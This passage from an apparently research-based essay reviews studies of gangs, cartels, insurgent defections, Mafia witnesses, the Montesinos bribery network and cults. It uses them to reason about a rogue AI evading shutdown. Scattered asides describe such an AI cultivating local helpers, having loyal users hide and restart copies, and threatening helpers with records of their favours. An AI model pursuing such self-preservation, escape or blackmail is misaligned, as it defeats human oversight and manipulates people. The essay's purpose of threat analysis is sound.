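Blattman and colleagues tested this using the new administrative districts that the city drew in 1987. Some blocks were assigned to police stations and dispute-resolution offices farther away than before, while blocks just across the new border kept the nearer ones. The city then greatly expanded its security services over three decades. The researchers used their 2019 survey to compare pairs of nearby blocks on opposite sides of the new borders.

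Gangs governed about 23% more on blocks that were 400 metres closer to the state's offices. This effect was strongest where the location favoured drug sales and almost absent elsewhere. Residents of the closer blocks also reported about 11% more state help with disputes and disorder, but this estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change.

But the extra governing doesn't seem to have made residents more loyal. On average, people on blocks closer to the state trusted the gang no more and considered it no fairer. In areas suited to drug sales, being closer to the state reduced the standing of both the gang and the state. Gang leaders may have overestimated how much their neighbours loved them. Governing may also have limited the resentment that drug sales caused, or it may have helped the gang by giving the police fewer reasons to come.

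The researchers couldn't check this last explanation because there were no data on where the police went. They also had no block-level records of gangs from before 1987 and had to assume that the council hadn't drawn its borders around gang territory.

Medellín also tried to increase its presence directly in a two-year experiment, sending more civilian staff, but no extra police, into dozens of small neighbourhoods. On average, neither the quality of government nor its standing with residents improved, and Blattman and colleagues saw no sign that the gangs reacted. Results were better where the city already worked well. Where it had been weak, it raised expectations it didn't meet, and residents thought less of it than before.

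The gangs therefore had reason to stay in the short experiment because residents often had no better alternative, and in the longer expansion because gangs with profitable drug corners had more to protect. Blattman and colleagues warn that police crackdowns could similarly encourage gangs to govern more and court public support. They infer this from the effect of nearby police stations, as they did not study a crackdown. They would prefer to reduce the gangs' drug income, but acknowledge that poorer gangs might treat residents worse.

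An AI with something to protect might do the same. As investigators came closer, it could offer more help to the people who housed its servers or knew where they were. Judging by the residents of Medellín, such help wouldn't necessarily make people loyal.

### Which motives the studies can separate

The studies isolate hostility best, because the Afghan survey compared the effects of harm by two sides. Dependence and gratitude are harder to separate. When soldiers repaired a water supply in Iraq and attacks fell, residents may have wanted to keep the water, or they may have felt they owed the soldiers something. Researchers could test this by guaranteeing some projects regardless of what residents did and making others conditional on cooperation. Gratitude should lead residents to cooperate in both cases, but dependence should do so only when the project is conditional.

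Fear is the hardest motive to study. The basic model used for Iraq assumes that informers are anonymous, so it leaves out revenge against individual informers. In Medellín, about half of respondents thought that refusing to pay the gang's security fee would lead to threats or assaults. The others thought the gang would just stop protecting them. Two neighbours could therefore pay the same weekly fee, one out of fear and the other because the protection was worth the money.

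### Pablo Escobar and the poor of Medellín

Pablo Escobar, who led the Medellín drug cartel in the 1980s, gave poor residents reasons to be both grateful and afraid. According to 99% Invisible, he built housing and football pitches in the city's hillside districts and cultivated an image as a Robin Hood. In a 1983 speech quoted by Callejas Ochoa (2013), Escobar claimed friends among bishops, doctors and lawyers, but said his best friends lived in the slums, at the municipal rubbish dump.

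One of his projects housed 400 poor families, who named their neighbourhood after him. One resident said "Everyone should think well of him" in *Billionaire Drug Trafficker Rules*, a 1988 Los Angeles Times report. Its headline described the cartel as safe in its Colombian base.

Other people in the city had good reason not to criticise Escobar. The mayor, William Jaramillo, had openly criticised the cartel, but he stopped after serious threats and sent his wife and children to live in the United States. The Los Angeles Times reported that few people openly defied the cartel. *From most violent to resilient city* reports that drug-trafficking organisations also relied on armed groups whose duties included killing traitors. Praise for Escobar under these conditions is weak evidence of affection, and the absence of criticism is even weaker evidence.

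Some residents also depended on Escobar. The cartel recruited young people from the hillside districts, where many had few other prospects, and their neighbours saw them come home with expensive cars and clothes. Unlike recruits who relied on the cartel for wages, families who had moved into houses Escobar gave them already had what they needed from him, so any loyalty they still felt probably came more from gratitude or fear than from dependence.

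The authorities may have added to Escobar's support. As the cartel grew, the police began to use military tactics in Medellín's poor districts, and 99% Invisible describes increasingly violent clashes there. The Afghan findings suggest that this could have turned residents against the police, but nobody ran a comparable survey in Medellín at the time, so we can't tell how much of his protection came from hostility to the state.

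Colombian police killed Escobar in 1993, and homicides in Medellín later fell by 80% over a generation, Michigan Public (2013) reported. According to Colombia Reports' *Barrio Pablo Escobar*, he was responsible for more than 4,000 deaths, yet people in the neighbourhood he built continued to regard him as a saint with a "good heart" after he died. Their gratitude was probably real, since his death had removed much of the reason to fear him and he could no longer pay them.

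These were the families who had gained most from Escobar, and their children, so they don't represent the city. Still, their attitude suggests that a patron's crimes against strangers may do little to change the minds of people he has helped. Their gratitude could no longer help Escobar escape the police, but people who felt the same way about an AI might be able to restart it if one of them had kept a copy.

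## What made fighters, accomplices and officials change sides

Governments have tried to break up rebel armies and criminal networks by telling members it is safe to leave, paying them to leave, shortening the sentences of those who testify, and publishing a patron's secrets. It is hard to tell how well each method works, because governments often use several at once, and often when the patron is already in trouble.

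### Radio messages to the Lord's Resistance Army

The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group that began in Uganda in the 1980s and later moved into neighbouring countries, abducted many of its fighters as children. A fighter who wanted to leave might stay for fear of what soldiers or villagers would do to him. Radio stations in the region broadcast messages encouraging fighters to defect.

*The Reach of Radio* (Armand, Atwell and Gomes, 2020) collected data on the broadcasts and estimated their effect. Comparing places with and without radio coverage would have been misleading. The broadcasts would seem to cause violence if stations opened where the LRA was most active, and would seem more effective than they were if stations opened where the army had already restored order.

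The researchers used the terrain to get around this problem. A ridge can keep an FM signal out of one valley while the next valley, just as far from the transmitter, has clear reception. The LRA had no influence on where the ridges are, so the difference in reception is close to random. The researchers also divided the region into grid cells and compared each cell with its own past.

Suppose that attacks fall from ten a year to six in a cell that starts receiving the messages, and from nine to eight in a similar cell behind a ridge. The second cell suggests that attacks would have fallen by about one anyway. The estimated effect of the messages is therefore three fewer attacks, not four. (These numbers are invented.)

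Armand and colleagues found that the broadcasts increased defections and reduced deaths, violence against civilians and clashes with security forces. The effects were larger when cotton prices were high and smaller when peanut prices were high. The researchers could not establish exactly why, but high cotton prices may have improved a returning fighter's chance of finding work, while high peanut prices may have made it more profitable to stay with the group and steal.

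According to an earlier version of *The Reach of Radio*, the broadcasts also had a harmful effect, because the LRA responded to the loss of fighters by looting more to survive.

This is the strongest evidence that any of the methods caused people to leave. The main remaining doubt is whether something else reached the same valleys at the same time. For example, hills also block mobile phone signals, so calls from family might have persuaded the fighters who left. The study is also less informative about committed followers, because so many LRA fighters had never chosen to join.

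### Rewards and amnesty in Malaya

Communist guerrillas, most of them ethnic Chinese, fought the British colonial government of Malaya and then its independent successor from 1948 to 1960. About 2,700 guerrillas surrendered, while government forces killed about 6,700 and captured about 1,300.

Hugh Carleton Greene, who ran the government's information service in 1950 and 1951, wanted to spare guerrillas who surrendered and question them about their comrades, but many people inside and outside the government wanted to prosecute all of them. According to *That Million-Dollar MSK Bounty* (2008), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, the government never declared that it would not prosecute guerrillas who surrendered, but it prosecuted none of them. Aircraft dropped leaflets over the jungle with photographs of former guerrillas looking healthy and happy.

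Greene also raised the rewards for information. In June 1951 the government offered 80,000 Malayan dollars for capturing the Communist leader, Chin Peng, and 2,500 for an ordinary fighter. The reward for capturing Chin Peng alive later rose to 250,000. Guerrillas could claim half the public rate for turning in their own comrades, which gave commanders a reason to fear their guards. In April 1953 the bodyguards of a senior commander known as "Shorty" Kuk attacked him after reading the leaflets. The colonial secretary told the British parliament that the government had paid 41 rewards between January 1952 and October 1954 to people who killed comrades before surrendering (Hansard, 1954).

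The largest surrenders came in 1958, after independence and a new amnesty. One senior Communist, Chow Fong, helped bring in 118 guerrillas and earned 240,000 dollars. Another, Hor Lung, feared ending up like Kuk. He helped arrange 160 surrenders, received 247,000 dollars and used the money to start a successful business in Singapore.

An earlier amnesty had achieved very little. In September 1955 the government promised that anyone who surrendered would not be prosecuted for offences committed under Communist direction. Hansard (1955) records that the government dropped about 30 million leaflets publicising the offer, and that 29 guerrillas surrendered in the first six weeks. The six-week average for the whole conflict was about 26.

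The 1955 offer probably failed partly because it added little. Guerrillas who surrendered were already escaping prosecution, and the new terms still let the government restrict the liberty of anyone whose loyalty it doubted. They also set no deadline, so a fighter could wait to see how the war went. Chin Peng presented the offer as the start of peace negotiations and then rejected it, according to Time's *MALAYA*. Followers who hoped for a negotiated peace therefore had another reason to wait.

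Greene believed that propaganda and rewards would work only if the government was winning and everyone could see it. The events of 1955 and 1958 fit this view, but by 1958 independence had also removed one of the main reasons for fighting the British.

Historians also disagree about why the Communists lost. The leading explanation is the forced resettlement of rural Chinese in guarded villages, which made it harder for guerrillas to get food. Stubbs questions this in *Debating the Malayan Emergency* and cites many scholars who blame the Communists' own violence, which included destroying rubber trees that villagers depended on for their living, burning buses and murdering civilians. The government was also lucky that the Korean War raised rubber and tin prices, which nearly doubled the government's revenue.

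Nearly 250 guerrillas who surrendered in 1950 and 1951 gave reasons for doing so. More than half said they disliked the party's policies, and over 40% mentioned friction within the movement or a sense of hopelessness. None mentioned a shortage of food. People who have just surrendered have good reason to say they never liked communism, so the share who disliked the party's policies may be exaggerated, but they had less obvious reason to hide hunger.

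### South Vietnam's Open Arms programme

In 1963, South Vietnam's government began a much larger programme called Chieu Hoi, or "Open Arms". It offered a pardon to Communist fighters and officials who defected, and gave them food, shelter, political lectures and some job training for about two months. Koch (1973), who had helped develop the programme, put the total at more than 194,000 defectors in a history written for RAND, *The Chieu Hoi Program in South Vietnam, 1963-1971*.

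That number is probably too high. American advisers thought only 8,000 to 10,000 of the first 16,000 were genuine. Koch gives two figures for 1964, 5,417 in the yearly count and more than 10,000 in the summary. The totals include porters and draft dodgers who had helped the Communists. The government also began paying people to bring defectors in, which gave them a reason to pass off neighbours as guerrillas, and Koch linked part of a surge in late 1968 to this scheme. Officials could not reliably track people who left the reception centres, so they did not know how many had settled down.

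Even an accurate total would not show how many people defected because of the programme. Some would have deserted anyway, and there was no comparison like the one between valleys with and without radio reception. The changes over time are more informative. Defections fell from 1,700 in May 1963 to fewer than 100 in November, when a coup overthrew President Ngo Dinh Diem after months of political crisis. In the first three months of 1968, during and after a major Communist offensive, 2,541 people defected, down from 10,603 in the same months of 1967. Defections peaked at 47,023 in 1969, as the government expanded into areas that the Communists had controlled.

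Once the government had controlled an area for a while, most people there who were willing to defect already had, so a fall in defections did not always mean the programme was failing.

#### Why ordinary fighters left

Most defectors had personal reasons. *Viet Cong Motivation and Morale* (Carrier and Thomson, 1966) draws on interviews with former fighters and the personnel cards of more than a thousand defectors. The reasons Koch reports from this research include poor food, illness, fear of dying without a decent burial, constant supervision and worry about family.

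Few of those interviewed mentioned Communist defeats, and many still expected the Communists to win. They seem to have left because they wanted to survive the war, whoever won it. This is evidence against any theory that followers leave because they think their patron is losing.

Whether they had joined by choice also seemed to matter. In interview data from the researcher Paul Berman, which Koch reproduces, defectors whom the Communists had forced to join had served a median of 7.5 months before leaving, compared with 36 months for volunteers. Part of the gap may reflect when people joined, because the Communists relied more on force after 1962 and recent conscripts could not yet have served for years. The data also leave out everyone who never defected.

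#### Why senior Communists stayed

Very few senior Communists defected. A 1966 study by the Simulmatics Corporation, an American research firm, concluded that hardship would not persuade them to change sides unless they also had a political justification. Many had risen from peasant families to positions they could never have reached in traditional Vietnamese society, and they could expect to lose that status if they left.

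In April 1967 the South Vietnamese government promised to help defectors find careers that matched their experience and ability. American officials had pressed for the policy, but most South Vietnamese ministers disliked it. Many South Vietnamese officials had lost relatives or friends to the people they were now supposed to employ. The army eventually agreed to let former Communist officers take an examination for a commission, but none had volunteered by the end of 1971. Robert Komer, who had run the American side of the wider effort, said the policy's results were "almost nil".

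This was a clear failure, but it doesn't prove that convinced Communists would have refused a good offer. The government had hardly made one.

#### Broken promises and reprisals

In late November 1964 some 4,000 Communists surrendered in one southern province after a propaganda campaign. The ministry in Saigon had told nobody in the province about the campaign, so the province had no food, housing or medical care for them. Most left within a week, once they realised the government would not keep its promises. Koch called this a potent psychological victory for the Communists.

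Smaller failures also did damage. Some officials took a cut of defectors' allowances. Defectors needed an identity card to find work, and the security check for one sometimes took six to eight months. News of these problems reached fighters still in the jungle, and Communist propagandists used it. Interviews with defectors showed that many others were ready to leave but didn't know how they would support their families.

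The Communists treated defection as a crime punishable by death. In late 1968 they entered a village near Can Tho at night and killed the whole family of a defector who had guided allied troops to Communist bases. Fear of such killings must have kept some people from leaving. But commanders also tightened supervision to prevent defections, and the fighters they suspected became more resentful.

Most defectors stayed loyal to their new side. None is recorded as rejoining the Communists during the 1968 offensive, and many fought hard to defend the reception centres. The threat of execution may have helped the government by making it very dangerous to return.

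The Communists still won the war in 1975. The analyst Konrad Kellen had argued that too few people ever defected to seriously weaken them, and that many defectors still believed in the cause.

### Shorter sentences for Mafia witnesses

Members of the Sicilian Mafia are supposed to observe *omertà*, a code of silence towards the authorities. In 1984 Tommaso Buscetta, a senior member, began describing the organisation to the magistrate Giovanni Falcone. His testimony was central to the "maxi-trial" in Palermo, where a court convicted more than 300 defendants in December 1987.

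Buscetta informed on the Mafia before Italy had a general law rewarding members who did so. His allies had lost a war inside the Mafia, and his enemies had killed several of his relatives, including two sons. He also said the new leaders had betrayed the Mafia's values, which let him present his testimony as a kind of loyalty. This resembles the political justification that the Simulmatics researchers thought a senior Communist would need.

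A 1991 law then offered reduced punishment, protection and financial help to members who cooperated. *Accomplice-Witnesses, Organized Crime and Corruption* (Acconcia, Immordino and colleagues, 2009) models how generous such a law should be. In the model, the best level of leniency depends on how well the state can protect witnesses, how reliable their testimony is, how closely the criminals stick together and how much outside help they have, for example from corrupt officials.

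A simple example, which is not from their model, shows why protection matters. Suppose a Mafia member has a 40% chance of a 20-year sentence if he stays silent, or eight years on average. If he testifies, he will serve five years, and there is a 10% chance that the Mafia will kill him or a relative. He considers such a killing as bad as 40 years in prison, so the risk adds the equivalent of four years. Testifying is therefore as bad as nine years in prison, and he stays silent. If the state halves the risk, the total falls to seven years and he testifies.

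The state could get the same result by cutting his sentence to three years. But this would also make crime less risky for everyone who expected to be able to testify later, while better protection would not shorten anyone's sentence.

*Accomplice Witnesses and Organized Crime*, the published version of this research by Piccolo, Immordino and colleagues, compared Italian data from before and after the 1991 law. The law appeared to deter crime and help prosecutors, and its effect depended on how efficient the courts were. A before-and-after comparison can't easily separate the law's effects from those of other events at the time. In 1992 the Mafia murdered Falcone and another leading magistrate, Paolo Borsellino, and the state responded with a crackdown that could also have deterred crime and produced more convictions. The link with court efficiency makes the law a more plausible cause, although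 a crackdown might also work better where courts are efficient.

The model used by Acconcia and colleagues predicts a lower conviction rate when more witnesses talk, and they report that the evidence supports the model's predictions. This may be because prosecutors offer witnesses more when convictions are hard to get.

#### False testimony and revenge

Offenders can get leniency by giving testimony that prosecutors find useful, even if it is false. In 1985 an Italian court sentenced the television presenter Enzo Tortora to ten years in prison, largely because members of the Camorra, the Naples crime organisation, had falsely accused him of belonging to it. An appeal court acquitted him the next year.

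The danger depends on what the witness claims. If a witness says where somebody has hidden a server, police can go and look. It's much harder to check who ordered a crime in a private conversation, especially if several witnesses have had time to agree on a story.

Witnesses also put their families at risk. In 1993 the Mafia kidnapped the twelve-year-old son of Santino Di Matteo, a member who was cooperating with prosecutors, to make Di Matteo withdraw his testimony. It killed the boy in 1996. If a state protects only the witness, few people may be willing to testify.

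### The Montesinos videos

Vladimiro Montesinos ran Peru's intelligence service under President Alberto Fujimori in the 1990s and bribed much of the country's elite. He demanded written receipts and secretly filmed many of the payments to have proof of the recipients' guilt. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses the receipts and videos to work out what he paid, mostly from 1998 to 2000.

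| Who he bribed | Usual monthly payment | Estimated monthly total | How many he needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | $5,000 to $10,000 for senior judges | $250,000 | Three of the five on the Supreme Court, and some in lower courts |
| Opposition politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 | Ten of 69 for a majority in Congress |
| Television owners | $500,000 to $1.5 million for the largest channels | Over $3 million | Every widely watched channel |

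The total for judges is partly a guess, because the records are incomplete.

#### Why television cost so much

The last column explains much of the difference in price. If one congressman asked for too much, Montesinos could go to another. He paid twelve to switch parties, two more than he needed, so that no single one could threaten his majority. He also paid five others to stay in their parties and inform on them. A television owner was much harder to replace, because one popular station could have broadcast the truth to millions of people even if Montesinos had bought every other channel.

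If control of the news were worth $10 million a month to a ruler, but only if all five channels cooperated, any one owner could deprive the ruler of the whole $10 million by refusing. Each owner could therefore demand a large payment, no matter how many of the others had already agreed.

McMillan and Zoido argue that television was also expensive because it could bring the public into the conflict. When millions see the same broadcast, each knows the others have seen it too, so people have less reason to fear that they would be protesting alone.

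They express the argument with a value V(M, J), where M is 1 if Montesinos controls the media and 0 if he doesn't, and J is the same for the judges. They suggest that

V(1, 1) > V(1, 0) > 0 and V(0, 1) = 0

Controlling the media was useful to him even without the judges, though controlling both was better. Controlling only the judges was useless because the media could still expose him.

Part of the explanation may simply be that television owners were rich and would not have noticed a few thousand dollars. But the channels were heavily in debt, which should have made their owners easier to bribe. One owner, Baruch Ivcher, said he had turned down $19 million.

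#### How the network held together and fell apart

Montesinos could not go to court to enforce his bargains. He usually paid by the month, so that anyone who betrayed him would lose future income. His staff monitored the news around the clock to check that the channels were doing what he had paid for. He constantly talked about friendship and teamwork, but he could also use the recordings to threaten anyone who wavered, including the president.

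On 14 September 2000 an opposition congressman, Fernando Olivera, played one of the videos at a press conference. It showed Montesinos paying another congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to change parties. Montesinos ordered the television owners to play the story down and warned them, "If I am screwed, then so are all of you." But he had never bought Channel N, a cable station with only tens of thousands of viewers, and it showed the video again and again. The other channels then began showing it too. Montesinos and Fujimori eventually fled the country, and Fujimori resigned by fax from Japan. More than 1,400 people later faced criminal charges.

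The television owners had learned nothing new about Montesinos, since they had been taking his money for months, but their view of what everyone else would do had probably changed. Enough people had seen or heard of the video that hiding it no longer seemed possible, and an owner who stayed loyal might be the last. This resembles the cascades Kuran described, except that people were abandoning a paid bargain, not revealing a hidden opinion.

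#### An exposure that failed

Peruvians had heard serious accusations before. In 1997 Ivcher's Channel 2 reported that the intelligence service had tortured its own agents for talking to the press, and that Montesinos's income was far higher than his salary. The government took away Ivcher's citizenship, so he could no longer legally own a television channel, and a friendly judge gave control of Channel 2 to shareholders loyal to Montesinos. People protested noisily in Lima, foreign critics objected, and several newspapers and magazines kept criticising the government, but the regime lasted three more years.

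The video was better evidence than a report about tax returns, because anyone could watch the money changing hands. Kouri's claim that the money was a personal loan from the head of the secret police probably made matters worse. The government was also weaker in 2000 than in 1997. Economic growth had averaged only 1.2% a year since 1998, and many people thought Fujimori had rigged the election that May. We can't tell from one case whether the same video would have ended the regime three years earlier.

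### Which methods worked on whom

| Method | Who mostly responded | Was the patron already losing? | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio messages to the LRA | Fighters, many of them abducted | Not tested | Strong |
| Rewards and fair treatment in Malaya | Ordinary fighters, and some leaders near the end | Yes, when the largest groups surrendered | Weak, because many policies changed at once |
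| Pardons in South Vietnam | Low-ranking fighters, many of them conscripts | No, but the government had to be stable and nearby | Weak, because the counts are unreliable |
| Shorter sentences in Italy | Mafia members facing prison or enemies within the Mafia | Not necessarily | Moderate |
| Exposure in Peru | Paid accomplices | Weakened, but still in control | Suggestive, from one case |

Believers were the hardest to move, and money was rarely enough. Hor Lung accepted a fortune, but only after his side had been losing for years and he had begun to fear his own comrades. Buscetta could tell himself that the Mafia had betrayed him first. An offer to a believer may therefore work better if it lets the person leave without admitting that the original loyalty was foolish. (Religious groups, where belief matters most, may be different again.)

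Paid accomplices cared less about justification, but many were afraid of what the patron could reveal. McMillan and Zoido suggest offering immunity and cash to those who inform on corrupt networks. Immunity would have made Montesinos's videos much less threatening to the people in them, though still embarrassing. An AI that kept records of every favour its helpers had done could threaten them in the same way.

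A patron's decline also matters less than Greene thought, at least for people who never had much faith in the cause. Many defectors in South Vietnam expected the Communists to win. They left when they could reach a government stable enough to protect them, and stopped when it seemed about to collapse. A safer life outside could therefore persuade people to leave even if they still thought the patron would survive.

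The promises had to be true by the time the first people acted on them. The Malayan government could drop photographs of healthy former guerrillas because it had treated them well. The 4,000 people who surrendered in South Vietnam in 1964 found nothing ready for them, and those who went back could tell others what had happened. If the first engineer to report a hidden copy of an AI went to prison despite a promise of leniency, the next engineer would probably keep quiet.

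The number of defectors was a poor measure of success. South Vietnam counted more than 194,000, but the Communists could replace the fighters who left, and South Vietnam lost the war. A single leaked video was enough to start the collapse of Montesinos's network, because he could not make people forget what they had seen.

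## Studies of charismatic movements: who stays, who leaves, and what a siege does

Religious movements can lose most of their recruits within a couple of years, even though committed believers were the hardest rebels and criminals to win over. The people who remain can be extremely loyal, and officials have sometimes strengthened that loyalty.

### How many recruits stay

From the mid-1970s, parents in Britain and the United States heard that new religious movements were brainwashing their adult children with methods that were almost impossible to resist or reverse. Some paid tens of thousands of pounds or dollars to "deprogrammers", who kidnapped converts and held them until they gave up their beliefs. One of the most feared movements was the Unification Church, whose members, popularly known as Moonies, believed that its Korean founder, Sun Myung Moon, was the Messiah.

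The sociologist Eileen Barker tested the brainwashing claim in *The Making of a Moonie* (1984). As Barker (2011) recalls in *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, the study tracked more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. Ninety per cent did not join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. The Spectator's review of the book (1984) reported that 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later.

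Barker also lived in the movement's centres for days or weeks at a time and interviewed randomly chosen members, usually for eight hours or more. According to BRIN, a database of British religious statistics, 224 members and 217 workshop guests filled in questionnaires. At about the same time, an American psychologist followed 104 potential converts and got very similar results.

These results are strong evidence that the workshops did not leave people helpless. They may even overstate the movement's appeal, because everyone in the study had already agreed to attend a workshop.

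The movement was also much smaller than people thought. When Barker said on the radio that it had fewer than 150 members in Britain, listeners called the station to object, and the chair of an anti-cult group protested that he knew of hundreds who had joined. Both could have been right, since so many recruits left. Barker (2018), in *The Unification Church*, adds that people were more likely to count converts than leavers, and that members were visible because they spent long hours in public places. Officials could easily make the same mistake when estimating how many people would defend an AI.

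Defenders of the mind-control theory reply that 4% is a lot of people to turn into full-time missionaries after a short workshop. They also say that nobody claims the methods work on everyone, and that the methods are better at keeping members than at recruiting them.

The first reply matters for an AI with a very large audience. If a hypothetical AI had 100 million users and only one in 10,000 would hide a copy of it, it would still have 10,000 potential helpers. Counting workshop guests can't settle the claim about keeping members, because that claim concerns the few who stayed.

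### How leaving becomes unthinkable

In *Using the Bounded Choice Model as an Analytical Tool* (2004), the sociologist Janja Lalich examines people who stayed to the end in Heaven's Gate, a group whose leader and 38 other members killed themselves in a California mansion in March 1997. The study draws on interviews with former members and relatives, and on the group's own writings and recordings.

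Lalich thinks four things work together in such groups. Members have an emotional bond with a leader, and a belief system that explains everything and tells them exactly how to be saved. The group has explicit rules, and members learn from one another how to think and behave. Lalich calls the result a "self-sealing system", in which everything seems to confirm the belief and contrary evidence has no effect. Lalich uses the term "bounded choice" for the situation of the most dedicated members, who still make choices but can no longer imagine a life outside the group.

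Marshall Applewhite and Bonnie Nettles, the founders of Heaven's Gate, recruited their first few dozen followers in Los Angeles in 1975 by promising that a spaceship would take them to a higher level of existence. The two often disappeared for long periods. Some followers drifted away, while those who stayed became more dependent on the founders.

In 1976 the founders gathered everyone at a campsite in Wyoming and imposed strict discipline. Members took new names, and each had to report every twelve minutes in case the leaders needed something. Rules eventually covered the diameter of a pancake and the amount of toothpaste on a brush. The leaders often said what they planned to do and told followers to decide for themselves, but everyone knew which decision would let them stay.

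Heaven's Gate quickly shrank by half or more. Lalich argues that the pressure to conform then became more effective because the sceptics had gone. The departures seem to have made the remaining group harder to break up, whereas in Kuran's theory each departure encourages the next, so a few defections can set off a collapse.

Lalich's theory is difficult to test because it can explain members who stay as having bounded choices and members who leave as not yet having reached that state. Heaven's Gate is also famous because of how it ended, and many groups with similar rules may have faded away. Barker's results suggest that this is common. Barker doubts that either total outside control or completely free choice explains why people join. Many young people joined the Unification Church because it offered something they felt their lives lacked.

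Lalich could answer that bounded choice is a theory about the most dedicated members, not about everyone who attends a workshop. This seems right, so the two accounts are mostly compatible. Barker's figures describe a large group of curious people, most of whom soon lost interest, while Lalich describes a few dozen who stayed, some for more than 20 years.

Most people who are fond of a chatbot have jobs, relatives and other sources of information, so they are more like Barker's guests. A small group hiding an AI might become more like Lalich's believers, because secrecy would cut them off from anyone who disagreed.

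### What made members leave

In *Leaving Cults* (1987), the sociologist Stuart Wright compared 45 people who had left a movement voluntarily with 45 who were still members. They came from the Unification Church, Hare Krishna and the Children of God, with 15 leavers from each. Everyone answered a questionnaire and gave an interview lasting one to two hours.

Wright identified five things that could lead a member to leave:

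- Contact with the outside world ended the member's isolation.
- Two members fell in love and became more committed to each other than to the movement.
- The transformation of the world that the movement had promised seemed no closer.
- The group stopped giving the member the affection of a family.
- The leaders broke their own rules. One Hare Krishna devotee was shocked that the movement's founder, supposedly a sinless man, condoned lying and stealing.

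Arthur Dole's *Book Review* (1991) criticises the study severely. Wright found the leavers by advertising on college campuses and asking those who replied to suggest others, so they may not have been typical. The movements provided access to the current members and might have chosen contented ones, which would make the difference between leavers and stayers look larger than it was. Dole also disputes Wright's conclusion that the interviews contain almost no evidence of brainwashing, pointing out that some members had heard they would lose their salvation if they left.

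Dole, who was convinced that brainwashing exists, was hardly neutral, but these criticisms are reasonable. Wright's study is better evidence of what kinds of events precede a departure than of how often each one causes it.

Some people left for even more ordinary reasons. The sociologist James Beckford found that former Unification Church members in Britain tended to leave because of problems such as uncomfortable living conditions, not because they had changed their minds about its teachings. Many Communist fighters in Vietnam also left because they were hungry, ill or worried about their families.

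In a separate 1986 study, Wright and a colleague, Piper, found that parental disapproval was the most important factor explaining why young people left. Barker observed that converts whose parents had them kidnapped often went back more fanatical than before. Both findings can be true, because parents who disapprove can still offer their child somewhere to go, while a kidnapping may destroy the trust the child would need to come home.

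Barker also found that members would discuss doubts with a sociologist who lived among them but did not belong. They couldn't easily do this with outsiders, whom they considered satanic, or with fellow members, who might feel obliged to report them to the leaders. Someone having second thoughts about hiding an AI might need a similar person to talk to, especially if they could otherwise confide only in the AI.

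In the movements Wright studied, a couple's attachment to each other competed with their loyalty to the leader. Love might affect an AI's followers differently, because for someone in love with the AI itself, the attachment and the loyalty are the same thing. A new relationship with another person might still compete with that loyalty.

### When a prophecy fails

In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter argued that clear disproof could strengthen a belief and make people try harder to convert others, under five conditions. The believers had to be deeply convinced and to have done things for the belief that were hard to undo. The belief had to be specific enough for events to refute it, and the believers had to recognise that this had happened. They also needed the support of other believers.

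Their evidence came from a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who said she received messages from extraterrestrials. Martin predicted a great flood on 21 December 1954 and promised that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group, pretending to believe. When neither the saucers nor the flood came, Martin announced that the group had spread so much light that the world had been spared. According to the book, followers who had avoided reporters then began calling them and looking for converts.

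Festinger later developed the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people are uncomfortable when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their actions, and try to reduce the conflict. Someone who has given up a career for a prophecy can reduce the conflict by finding a reason to think the prophecy was true after all.

#### What the archive showed

In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) used Festinger's newly unsealed papers to check the original account. The group had been seeking converts long before the flood was due. Martin's messages from April 1954 included instructions to find followers, and her most important supporter, the physician Charles Laughead, published the prophecy in a magazine that September. In his notes from 18 December, Riecken wrote that newspaper publicity had led to "a great deal of proselytizing".

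Afterwards the group broke up. An observer who arrived on Christmas Day saw no recruitment and no leadership. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. She later attracted new followers under the name Sister Thedra, but none of the 24 volumes of teachings they compiled contains a defense of the prophecy.

The researchers had also encouraged the beliefs they were there to observe. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, they and their paid observers made up a third of the group. One observer invented a dream in which a shining man rescued her from a flood, and Martin took the observer's arrival as independent confirmation of the prophecy.

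Martin believed Riecken had special spiritual importance. On the night the saucers failed to come, Riecken mocked her first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken asked for help with his doubts. Laughead replied that he had given up just about everything and said, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken then went back inside and declared that his faith had returned. Martin brightened and started writing the message that explained why the world had survived.

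Kelly concludes that Riecken drove these events, including Laughead's speech. Laughead may well have meant what he said, but we can't know whether he would have said it to anyone else, or whether Martin would have recovered without Riecken's encouragement. Undercover officers who joined a group hiding an AI could have the same effect, since each pretended believer would give the real ones another reason to continue.

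#### What still stands

Kelly accepts that the group kept its belief for up to several days, and found no record that the Laugheads ever formally recanted. The Laugheads and Martin went on believing in extraterrestrials and later studied psychic messages together in Latin America. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that they became more committed to UFO belief despite the failed prophecy, and that Kelly should have paid more attention to this.

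Kelly answers that belief in UFOs in general had never depended on the flood Martin predicted. That distinction is fair for testing the 1956 claim, which was about a specific belief that events had refuted. It is less reassuring for anyone planning a shutdown, because someone might accept that one AI had made a false prediction and still be willing to hide the next AI that claimed special insight.

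The psychologist Cindy Harmon-Jones and a co-author defend the wider theory in *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026). They point out that the theory never predicted that belief would always intensify or that the effect would last forever. They also cite an experiment in which Christians read an article indicating that Jesus was not the son of God. Those who believed the article later expressed a stronger belief in his divinity.

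A large replication in 2024 gave mixed results. Students who wrote an essay against their own opinion moved towards the opinion in the essay, as dissonance theory predicts. But students who were given more choice about writing it did not move further, though the theory predicts they should. Harmon-Jones and her co-author reply that even students in the low-choice group felt fairly free to refuse. Dissonance may therefore be real, but changing an opinion after writing an essay is very different from staying loyal to a discredited leader for years.

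Studies of other groups mostly disagree with *When Prophecy Fails* (1956). Kelly's *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025) reviews the published cases and finds that the most common outcome of a failed prophecy is the end of the group. Earlier scholars had overestimated how often groups survive, partly because groups that still exist are easier to study. One influential review listed five groups as survivors, but two had disintegrated immediately and another had lost many members.

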